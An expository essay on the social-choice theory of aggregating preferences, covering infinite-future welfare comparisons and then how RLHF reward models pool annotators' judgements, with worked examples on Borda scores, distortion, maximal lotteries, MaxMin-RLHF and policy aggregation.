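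Another solution is to compare running totals, as Bowling and colleagues do for tasks that never end. This gives well-being in every period equal weight and counts every improvement, but it leaves some pairs of futures unranked. For example, suppose well-being in one future is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and in another it is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The first future's total is ahead by 1 after every odd period and behind by 1 after every even period. These leads average to zero, so we could call the two futures equally good, but averaging would still leave some other pairs unranked.

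Equal treatment can also conflict directly with the Pareto principle, depending on how much rearranging it allows. Suppose generations alternate between well-being of 1 and 0 forever:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

If we raise the second generation to 1, we get

1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

This future is better for one generation and worse for none, so by strong Pareto it is better overall. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn one into the other by changing which generation gets which number. If such changes never matter, the futures are equally good.

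We can avoid this contradiction by letting only finitely many generations swap places. But Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of infinite futures can treat generations equally in this weaker sense, satisfy strong Pareto and also be continuous. Continuity means that tiny changes in everyone's well-being never overturn a clear preference. Diamond's result doesn't apply to comparing running totals, because that method leaves some futures unranked.

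Giving every generation a positive weight is also only a partial solution. For the sum to stay finite, the weights must shrink so fast that a finite number of early generations effectively determines the result. With a discount factor of 0.9 per generation, the generations after the hundredth together get less than 0.003% of the weight. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed requiring that both the early generations and the long-run average be given some weight. This stops either from being ignored, but someone still has to choose how much each counts.

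The best reason to discount the far future is that it might not happen. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out, and each year that humanity survives is worth 1, the expected total is 1,000. The formula is the same as for a discount factor of 0.999, but here the factor is a probability, so it doesn't give later generations less weight if they exist. This works only if we are sure that the risk never falls close to zero. If there is any chance that humanity will survive forever, the expected total is infinite again.

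## What does a reward model trained on many people's judgements aggregate?

A reward model trained on thousands of people's judgements gives each chatbot answer a single score. Even with unlimited data, this score doesn't generally estimate how good those people think the answer is on average. The company training the chatbot may hope that it does, and Harsanyi's theorem gives some reason to want that average.

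For each comparison, the company training the reward model records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, then pools everyone's records without identifying who made each judgement. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer one answer to another, training pushes the reward model towards scores that predict a 60% chance of that answer being preferred. That figure could come from 100 people who find the answers almost equally good, or from two groups with strong, opposing preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

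### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% prefer B by 5. On average, B is better by 0.2, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

Now suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. People in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time, and people in the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 0.7% = 58.6% of comparisons. The score gap that predicts this is ln(0.586/0.414) = 0.35, so A gets the higher reward.

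The minority already pick B almost every time, so A would still win 58.5% of comparisons if they preferred B by 500 instead of 5. Further training can then turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. If the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour has a weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.35 makes the odds of giving A instead of B more than 30 times higher than before.

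Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave this information out. Most users gain slightly, while some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

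### Why more comparisons don't help

The company can't solve this problem by fitting the scores in a better way. A would also win 58.6% of comparisons in a population where everybody prefers A by 0.35. Average utility favours A in that population, but it favours B in the one above. Any method that uses only these comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

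*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited data and only two answers and two annotators. With a single annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

Halpern and colleagues point out an exception. Comparisons do reveal average utility if the probability of choosing an answer is a linear function of the utility gap. Suppose each unit of utility adds 10 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better answer, starting from 50%. If 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 20% prefer B by 5, the majority picks A 60% of the time and the minority never does, so A wins 48% of comparisons. This is 2 points below half, which correctly implies that B is better by 0.2 units on average. Because the relationship is linear, averaging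 people's probabilities is equivalent to averaging their utility gaps. But in this example the relationship can't stay linear for gaps above 5 units, since a gap of 6 would require a probability of 110%.

Recording who gave each answer would help more. If we ask each person to compare A and B twice, their two answers match 68% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time in the one where everyone is nearly indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out the whole mix of preferences, under some conditions on those preferences. But people might remember their first answer, and this method still measures how much they care by how consistently they choose.

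### The Borda score

With more than two answers, the reward model follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, we have unlimited comparisons covering every pair of answers equally, and the reward model can give each answer any score it likes. Then the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers in order of their Borda scores. The proof has two steps:

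1. The best fit makes the observed choices as probable as possible, so a tiny change to any answer's score makes no difference to the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, must equal its actual win rate.
2. The predicted win rate of an answer with score t is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers z, where r(z) is the score of z, σ is the logistic function, and an answer ties with itself. This average always rises with t. So an answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate.

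According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation in the first step, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Anderson and colleagues later stated the result about rankings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extended it to RLHF.

Suppose annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, and always choose the one they prefer. Sixty per cent prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

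| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A to both alternatives. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Borda's rule favours compromises that nobody ranks last. That can be a good way to settle a disagreement, but critics complain that the rule rewards blandness.

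The result also depends on which answers the company included. Without C, A would win. Arrow's independence condition rules this out, and normalising people's utilities had the same problem. A reward model does something very similar to normalising. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average, across people, of the share of answers that each person ranks below it. So each person's utilities become percentiles before they are averaged. A small improvement that moves an answer above ten others therefore counts for more than a huge improvement that moves it above one.

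Borda's rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

### What happened in experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested this on made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone gets a utility equal to the option's number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the number. The option at 0.9 is one of the best on average, but its Borda score is only 0.5, the same as the option at 0.4, because half the people rank it near the top and half rank it at the bottom. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average utilities.

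They then used real data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction an annotator had followed. The researchers tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, and counted how often the harmful answer got a higher reward than a safe one.

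| Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the paper's own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people would disagree. The cautious score comes from the bottom 1% of the range, so an answer that some people would hate gets a low score. The improvement came from this caution. When the same model used the middle of its range, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, worse than the ordinary reward model.

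A cautious score works well for judging whether an answer is harmful, because there we want the objectors' view to prevail. It would be a bad way to choose between answers about religion or politics, where some people will strongly object to almost any answer worth giving.

### Majority votes and duplicate answers

Some companies ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule. Each answer now wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given alternative, whether the majority was 51% or 99%, so its average win rate depends only on how many alternatives it beats. Ranking answers by that number is called Copeland's rule. In the table with three answers, A beats both of the others and gets the highest reward, whereas B got it when the company kept every label.

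Near-duplicate answers cause another problem. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about savings: put them in an index fund, repay debt or buy gold. The last two columns show what happens when the company adds a reworded copy of the gold answer.

| | Against fund | Against debt | Against gold | Average with one gold answer | Average with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | – | 40% | 80% | 60% | 66.7% |
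| Debt | 60% | – | 65% | 62.5% | 63.3% |

Repaying debt has the higher reward at first, but the index fund overtakes it once there are two gold answers, even though nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in practice, because language models write most of the candidate answers and often produce several versions of the same one.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. Each answer's weight is the chance that it is the nearest one to a random point in the space of possible answers. Two nearly identical answers about gold share the weight that one would have had, so the averages go back to roughly 60% and 62.5%. In a test where language models wrote the answers and acted as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

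Someone still has to decide which answers count as close together. "Take the aspirin" and "don't take the aspirin" have similar wording but give opposite advice, so a distance measure that treats them as duplicates would do more harm than good.

### When everyone agrees but the reward doesn't

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher Borda score, so a model that can give each answer any score will rank the two correctly. But real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared. They do this by calculating features of each answer and turning those into a score, so changing one answer's score changes others too.

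Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, like a broad family of similar methods, can give an answer that everyone prefers a lower reward than the alternative.

A small example shows how. Suppose the only features are detail and warmth, and there are four answers:

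| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | Slightly below 0 | Slightly above 0 |

The edit removes a tiny amount of detail and adds one and a half times that amount of warmth. Two thirds of annotators value detail and warmth equally, so they like the edit. The other third want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they like it too.

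If all the annotators compare every pair, the best fit is close to

reward = 0.36 × detail + 0.17 × warmth.

For each unit of detail the edit removes, the reward falls by 0.36 and rises by only 1.5 × 0.17 = 0.25. So the edited answer gets a lower reward than the original, even though everyone prefers it.

This happens because the model has only two weights and must use them to predict the two-to-one votes on the other pairs. Getting the edit wrong barely worsens the fit, since the edited answer is almost the same as the original. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits how large the weights can grow, and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how the model uses that budget.

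A reward model's error on a tiny edit matters because the same weights apply to large changes. A chatbot that follows this reward would give up 1.5 units of warmth for one unit of detail, and every annotator would dislike the result. The fitted reward equals 0.17 times the majority's utility minus 0.19 times the minority's. Because the minority's weight is negative, the reward isn't even a biased average of what people want, and it falls when the minority's utility rises and the majority's stays the same.

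A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Better data might help, since they also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair.

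Ge and colleagues instead propose a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another algorithm for linear rewards. On artificial and real data, this algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit.

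### The sign estimator

In October 2025, Aouad and colleagues proposed a simple change that recovers the ranking by average utility if one extra assumption holds. They first analyse how the usual fit treats people with strong preferences. If utilities are linear and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks an answer 50% of the time has a variance of 0.25, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so the first person gets about 25 times the weight of the second.

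The extra assumption is that people's differences from the average are symmetric. For example, for every person who likes an answer 2 more than average, there is another who likes it 2 less. In that case, the answer with the higher average utility also wins most comparisons. This is because symmetry makes two answers with the same average utility each win half the time, and raising the average utility of either one raises its chance of winning.

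Aouad and colleagues therefore choose the scores that correctly predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, ignoring how confident the predictions are. They call this the sign estimator because only the sign of each difference in scores matters. For linear utilities, the estimator's error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

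The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each a language model answering on behalf of a real person who had filled in a survey of about 500 questions. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63° with the usual fit and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° would be perfect. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was about 13% with the usual fit and under 8% with the sign estimator. A more complicated method that kept track of who gave each answer and sorted people into groups did less well. The results are encouraging, especially since the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, but real annotators may disagree in ways that simulated ones don't.

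The sign estimator doesn't help when a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers the alternative. A wins 58.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks A higher, and the students who need Pell Grants would still lose out. Symmetry fails badly in that population, because most people like A slightly more than average and a few like it far less.

The sign estimator can also violate unanimity. If annotators rank all the answers and every pair counts equally, it follows the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. Ge and colleagues show that when this rule is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce, it can place an answer below one that every annotator considers worse.

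### Richer representations

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that enabling reward models to make finer distinctions between answers improves aggregation in one way and worsens it in another.

In their example, three answers form a cycle, like the three friends' films, and each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. No scores can fit this cycle. Now suppose the model's features can't distinguish the first answer from the third. The model then has only two kinds of answer to compare, and each beats the other half the time, so the cycle is gone. But the model has to give the first and third answers the same score, so it can't predict which of them people prefer.

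Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining differences onto a single scale. They tested this on artificial preferences and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As the features became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they show that training the features and the scores together isn't guaranteed to find that level.

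Giving a reward model more features can't increase the smallest error it could achieve, because the model can always ignore a finer distinction and give both answers the same score. In the example with three answers, the smallest total error is the same whether or not the model can tell the first answer from the third, though the error moves from one part of the total to the other. If the total rises in an experiment, the cause must be in the fitting, such as imperfect training or limits on the scores.

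The division is still useful because the two parts need different remedies, and a company that measures only the total can't tell which problem it has. Better features can reduce embedding loss, but agreement cost remains however good the features are, because people's combined preferences don't fit on one scale.

### Whose labels count

Pooling everyone's labels also gives each person a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) derives these weights. It assumes that people's utilities are linear, that the questions in training resemble those in use, and that the finished system chooses between two answers with the probabilities its reward predicts. Under these assumptions, everyone's expected utility is the same as if the system picked a random annotator for each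 question and chose as that annotator would.

This follows from the same kind of equation as the Borda result, because fitting matches predicted choices to actual ones. In the population where A wins 58.6% of comparisons, the system gives A 58.6% of the time. A group that provides 20% of the labels therefore decides 20% of the answers, whatever its share of the people affected.

Recruitment can change which answer gets the higher reward. B has the higher average utility whenever the people who strongly prefer it make up more than 17% of the population, but it gets the higher reward only if they provide more than 32% of the labels. A company could try to correct for this gap by recruiting more of these people, but it would have to know how strongly they feel, which the comparisons don't measure.

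Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, if people choose without noise, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. This holds when the system answers at random in proportion to the votes, because a dishonest vote then only raises the chance of an answer you dislike. If the system always gives the answer with the highest reward, a lie about C can help A beat B, as it can under Borda's rule. Real chatbots usually fall between these two cases, because developers train them to favour high-reward answers more strongly than the annotators did.

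The paper applies this analysis to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, even the system that maximised average utility left some people worse off than if it had chosen at random. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about what was better and differed in how much they cared.

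### When disagreement is noise

Many developers would say this takes disagreement too seriously. Annotators get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button. If they are all trying to judge the same thing, a minority vote is usually a mistake, and pooling many votes is a good way to remove such mistakes. Halpern and colleagues accept that reward models have worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

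Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average utility if each judgement equals an answer's average utility plus a random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This holds except for some unusual error distributions. The errors can come from carelessness or from differences in taste, as long as they meet these conditions.

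This is plausible for questions like whether a summary leaves out the main point or whether a program runs. It is much less plausible for answers about Pell Grants, because the disagreement is mostly about answers that mention them and depends on who is judging. The kidney and food data fall in between. If people agree about which option is better and differ only in how much better, the majority's choice is also the best on average, so the reward model has no conflict between the two to resolve.

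A minority that cares intensely, like the one in the example with A and B, may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random annotator can lose almost all of the achievable utility when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They didn't find this pattern in any of their four datasets, where the losses were limited. But they estimated how much people cared from how consistently those people chose, so a minority with much more at stake could look the same as one that is merely sure of its answer.

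A company can check whether its annotators' disagreements are noise by recording who made each choice and testing whether a person's past choices help predict their next one better than the pooled data alone. If they don't, it is reasonable to treat the disagreement as noise. If they do, the annotators differ in some lasting way, such as in their values or how they read the instructions, and the company should find out what the difference is before it trains a chatbot on the pooled score.

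## What can be done when stakeholders' utilities cannot be summed?

A company that finds lasting disagreement among its annotators may still want the answer with the highest average utility, but may not be able to identify it from the comparisons it has collected. Asking annotators better questions can help. The company may also doubt that the annotators' utilities share a unit. Without a shared unit, there is no average to find, and the company needs either a method that never compares one annotator's gains with another's or a way to give them different answers.

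### How much the missing information can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by learning only from comparisons. It uses a concept from voting theory called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. With a distortion of 3, people might get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

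They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of choosing one answer over another is the logistic function of η times the utility gap. A higher η means that choices respond more sharply to utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

even with unlimited people. This is about η/2 when η is large. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, it picks the answer with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the formula above.

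| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises with η because a high η makes people choose almost the same way whether a gap in utility is large or very large, so their choices don't show its size. Suppose η is 5, and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority almost always choose it and the majority choose against it only 62% of the time. The other answers also tie with each other. The data would look the same if any other answer had the highest average utility, so a method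 can only guess which one does, and with many answers it will usually guess wrong.

These figures depend on where the zero is. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities, the averages become 1.20 and 1.08, so missing A lowers the average by only 10%. We also have to assume that Ann's 1 is worth the same as Ben's 1. Distortion therefore measures how far a method can fall short of the highest average, but it doesn't test whether averaging these utilities is meaningful.

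### Comparisons of answers the chatbot never gives

Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with η. The following example is based on their proof, with η = 5.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
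| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

C is the best answer, but suppose the original chatbot almost never gives it, so the penalty effectively limits the choice to A and B. If C is 150 times as common in the comparisons as A or B, the rewards for A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often because its few supporters always choose it, so B gets the higher reward, although A is six times as good on average. A also beats B in 71% of the very few direct comparisons between them.

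In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original chatbot gives. They find that when the two sets of answers match, RLHF with clipped rewards has distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons of answers that their original chatbot writes.

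### Maximal lotteries

We can also use the comparisons directly, without turning them into scores. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which instrument a child should learn first, and people rank the possible answers as follows:

- 30% prefer guitar to piano and piano to violin.
- 40% prefer piano to violin and violin to guitar.
- 30% prefer violin to guitar and guitar to piano.

Guitar beats piano with 60% of the vote, piano beats violin with 70%, and violin beats guitar with 70%. A standard reward model ranks piano first because piano has the highest average win rate, even though most people would rather the chatbot said guitar than piano.

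In a hypothetical game, two players each secretly name an instrument. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's instrument minus the share who prefer the opponent's.

| | Opponent names guitar | Opponent names piano | Opponent names violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Piano | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Violin | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

A player who always names the same instrument will lose to an opponent who expects it, but one who names guitar 40% of the time, piano 40% and violin 20% can't lose on average. Against guitar, the expected payoff is 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, and it is also 0 against piano and violin. These probabilities are the maximal lottery. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any other answer or mixture of answers. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always chooses that answer.

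This property also gives maximal lotteries the lowest possible distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that when people choose between X and Y, X's win rate exceeds one half by at most

(η/4) × (X's average utility) − (σ(η) − 1/2) × (Y's average utility),

where σ is the logistic function. Let X be the lottery and Y the answer with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time, so this expression can't be negative. With η at 5, 1.25 times the lottery's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best answer's, so the best answer is at most 2.53 times as good. A high Borda score only shows that an answer does well against a typical alternative, so the proof for Borda's rule has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

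Because nobody can list every answer a chatbot might give, Nash learning from human feedback makes whole chatbots the players in the game and trains a chatbot to win comparisons against versions of itself. Its distortion also meets the lower limit when changing behaviour is penalised, if we compare the trained chatbot with chatbots that stay at least as close to the original. It doesn't matter which pairs of answers people compared, as long as every pair comes up often enough. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would use the direct comparisons between A and B and favour A.

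Maximal lotteries still don't protect a minority that cares intensely. With only two answers, they work like a majority vote, so an answer that wins 58.6% of comparisons is always chosen, however much the minority dislikes it.

Randomising also has practical drawbacks. Two parents who ask the same question may get different advice, and so may one parent who asks twice. The company can't predict any particular answer when it checks the chatbot, and a random draw is a poor reason to give a family that has just bought a violin. Chatbots already vary their answers, so this may be tolerable for instruments. It would be much worse for medical doses or a bank's lending rules, where people expect similar cases to be treated alike. The company could make the draw once per user and keep to it, or show all three suggestions with reasons for each.

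### Asking each person a little more

Halpern and colleagues show that an average ignores how utility is distributed among people. In their example, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers average 2, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, favours the first. For two people, the products are 4 and 3.

With one comparison per person, each answer wins half the time, as it would if both answers gave everyone a utility of 2. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two cases, as in the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority.

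*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows what such questions can reveal when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In its main model, people always choose the answer they prefer, and the company can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility.

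Suppose the features are detail and warmth. The company picks a random direction, such as 0.6 more detail and 0.8 less warmth, and asks a random person to choose between two answers that differ in that direction. It records the direction if the person chooses the first answer and zero otherwise. Averaged over all directions, the record for one person is 0.318 times that person's weights, because the parts of the directions perpendicular to those weights cancel out. Averaging over people and dividing by 0.318 therefore gives people's average weights, which determine every answer's average utility.

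This doesn't contradict the lower limit on distortion, because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size (their squares add up to 1). By assuming this, they compare utilities between people, counting someone who hardly cares what a chatbot says as much as someone who relies on it for medical advice.

One comparison per person can't reveal how much people differ. In one population, half the people want more detail and half want less, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, half want more warmth and half want less, and nobody cares about detail. Every question splits both populations evenly. Suppose the company instead asks each person two questions:

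1. Would you prefer an answer that is more detailed and warmer?
2. Would you prefer an answer that is more detailed and colder?

People who care only about detail give the same reply to both questions, and people who care only about warmth give opposite replies. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are sufficient to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. A single graded question can also be enough. If the company asks who would *strongly* prefer more detail, half of the first population and nobody in the second will say yes.

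With the whole distribution of people's utilities, a company could maximise the average minus a penalty for how much the utilities vary, or choose a small set of answers so that most people like at least one of them.

Another option is to ask people for the best of three answers. Suppose A, B and C each win half of their pairwise comparisons. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each will be the favourite of a third of them. But if A and B appeal to the same people, they split that support, and C is the favourite of up to half. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies models that allow tastes to be related in this way. According to Halpern and colleagues, it shows that best-of-three choices identify such models almost completely under suitable conditions. Response times could also help, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, though they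 are also faster when the answers are short.

Collecting more comparisons from each person isn't enough if the company still pools them the same way. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with many comparisons per person, their lower limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses every majority vote. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries are both such methods. In the example where 20% of people love A, if that minority were slightly smaller, A would still have the highest average utility but would lose to every other answer, so a company that wanted to choose A would have to overrule all of those majorities.

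### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of annotators. Their method has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
2. Train the chatbot. At each step, find the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

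In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A chatbot trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each group preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original model.

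| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the second group without hurting the first. However, the main experiment trained its two reward models on equally large groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison. With only 50 test prompts, an eight-point difference could easily be chance. Real annotators are unlikely to fall into such clearly separate groups. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of compute because it requires several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

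A more basic problem is that maximin requires knowing which group is worse off. Suppose the first group's average reward is 2 and the second's is 1, so developers train the chatbot to raise the second group's reward. Adding 3 to all of the second group's rewards would fit that group's comparisons equally well, but developers would then train the chatbot to raise the first group's reward instead. They could avoid this by using each group's win rate against the original model, because win rates have a fixed scale, although a 55% win rate isn't necessarily an equal benefit to both groups.

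### Ranking policies by how many are worse

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia avoid the problem of scale by using only each person's ranking of policies. For each person, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person considers worse. Doubling Ann's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change her ranking, so it doesn't change these scores.

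There are infinitely many policies, so we need a way to measure shares of them. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape, usually with many dimensions, and a share of the policies is a fraction of the shape's volume. For example, suppose a robot divides its day among three jobs, and Ann, Ben and Cat each care about a different one. The possible divisions form a triangle, so shares of them are measured by area. Giving each job a third of the day is better for Ann than 56% of the possible divisions, and the same is true for Ben and Cat.

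However many people there are, there is always some policy that each of them prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives. The proof uses the shape's centre of mass. For each person, a flat cut through the centre separates the policies they consider worse than it from those they consider better. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The centre of mass does not depend on what people want, so Alamdari and colleagues instead search for the policy that every person prefers to the largest possible share of alternatives, which is often much better. They also adapt a rule that lets any group containing x% of the people veto x% of the policies.

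In one experiment, a robot could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different one. Their rewards had different, randomly chosen scales. The table gives the results after rescaling each person's return so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1.

| Rule | Inequality (Gini index, 0 is equal) | Geometric mean of returns |
|---|---|---|
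| Largest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda's rule | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest share that everyone can reach | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum gave almost no weight to one person's rewards. But the comparison puts the sum and maximin at an unnecessary disadvantage, because they used the original rewards while the table reports everyone's results on the range-normalised scale. A sum of range-normalised rewards would have been a better baseline.

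Measuring volume also brings back the problem of duplicate options. Suppose a robot can do a job for Ann or a job for Ben. The method divides its time equally, which each of them prefers to half the policies. Now suppose the robot gets a second button that also starts Ben's job, which changes neither person's preferences nor what the robot can do. Most policies now spend more time on Ben's job than on Ann's, so Ben considers an equal split better than only 25% of them, while Ann considers it better than 75%. To make these percentages equal, the method gives Ben 71% of the robot's time.

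The method also needs everyone's complete reward function and a full model of the environment. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions would require better algorithms, so the method is far from usable for chatbots.

### Keeping people's rewards apart

A developer can also keep a separate reward for each person or value and choose the weights later. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that learns policies for many different trade-offs and watches how its user reacts. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and, without retraining, switches to another policy.

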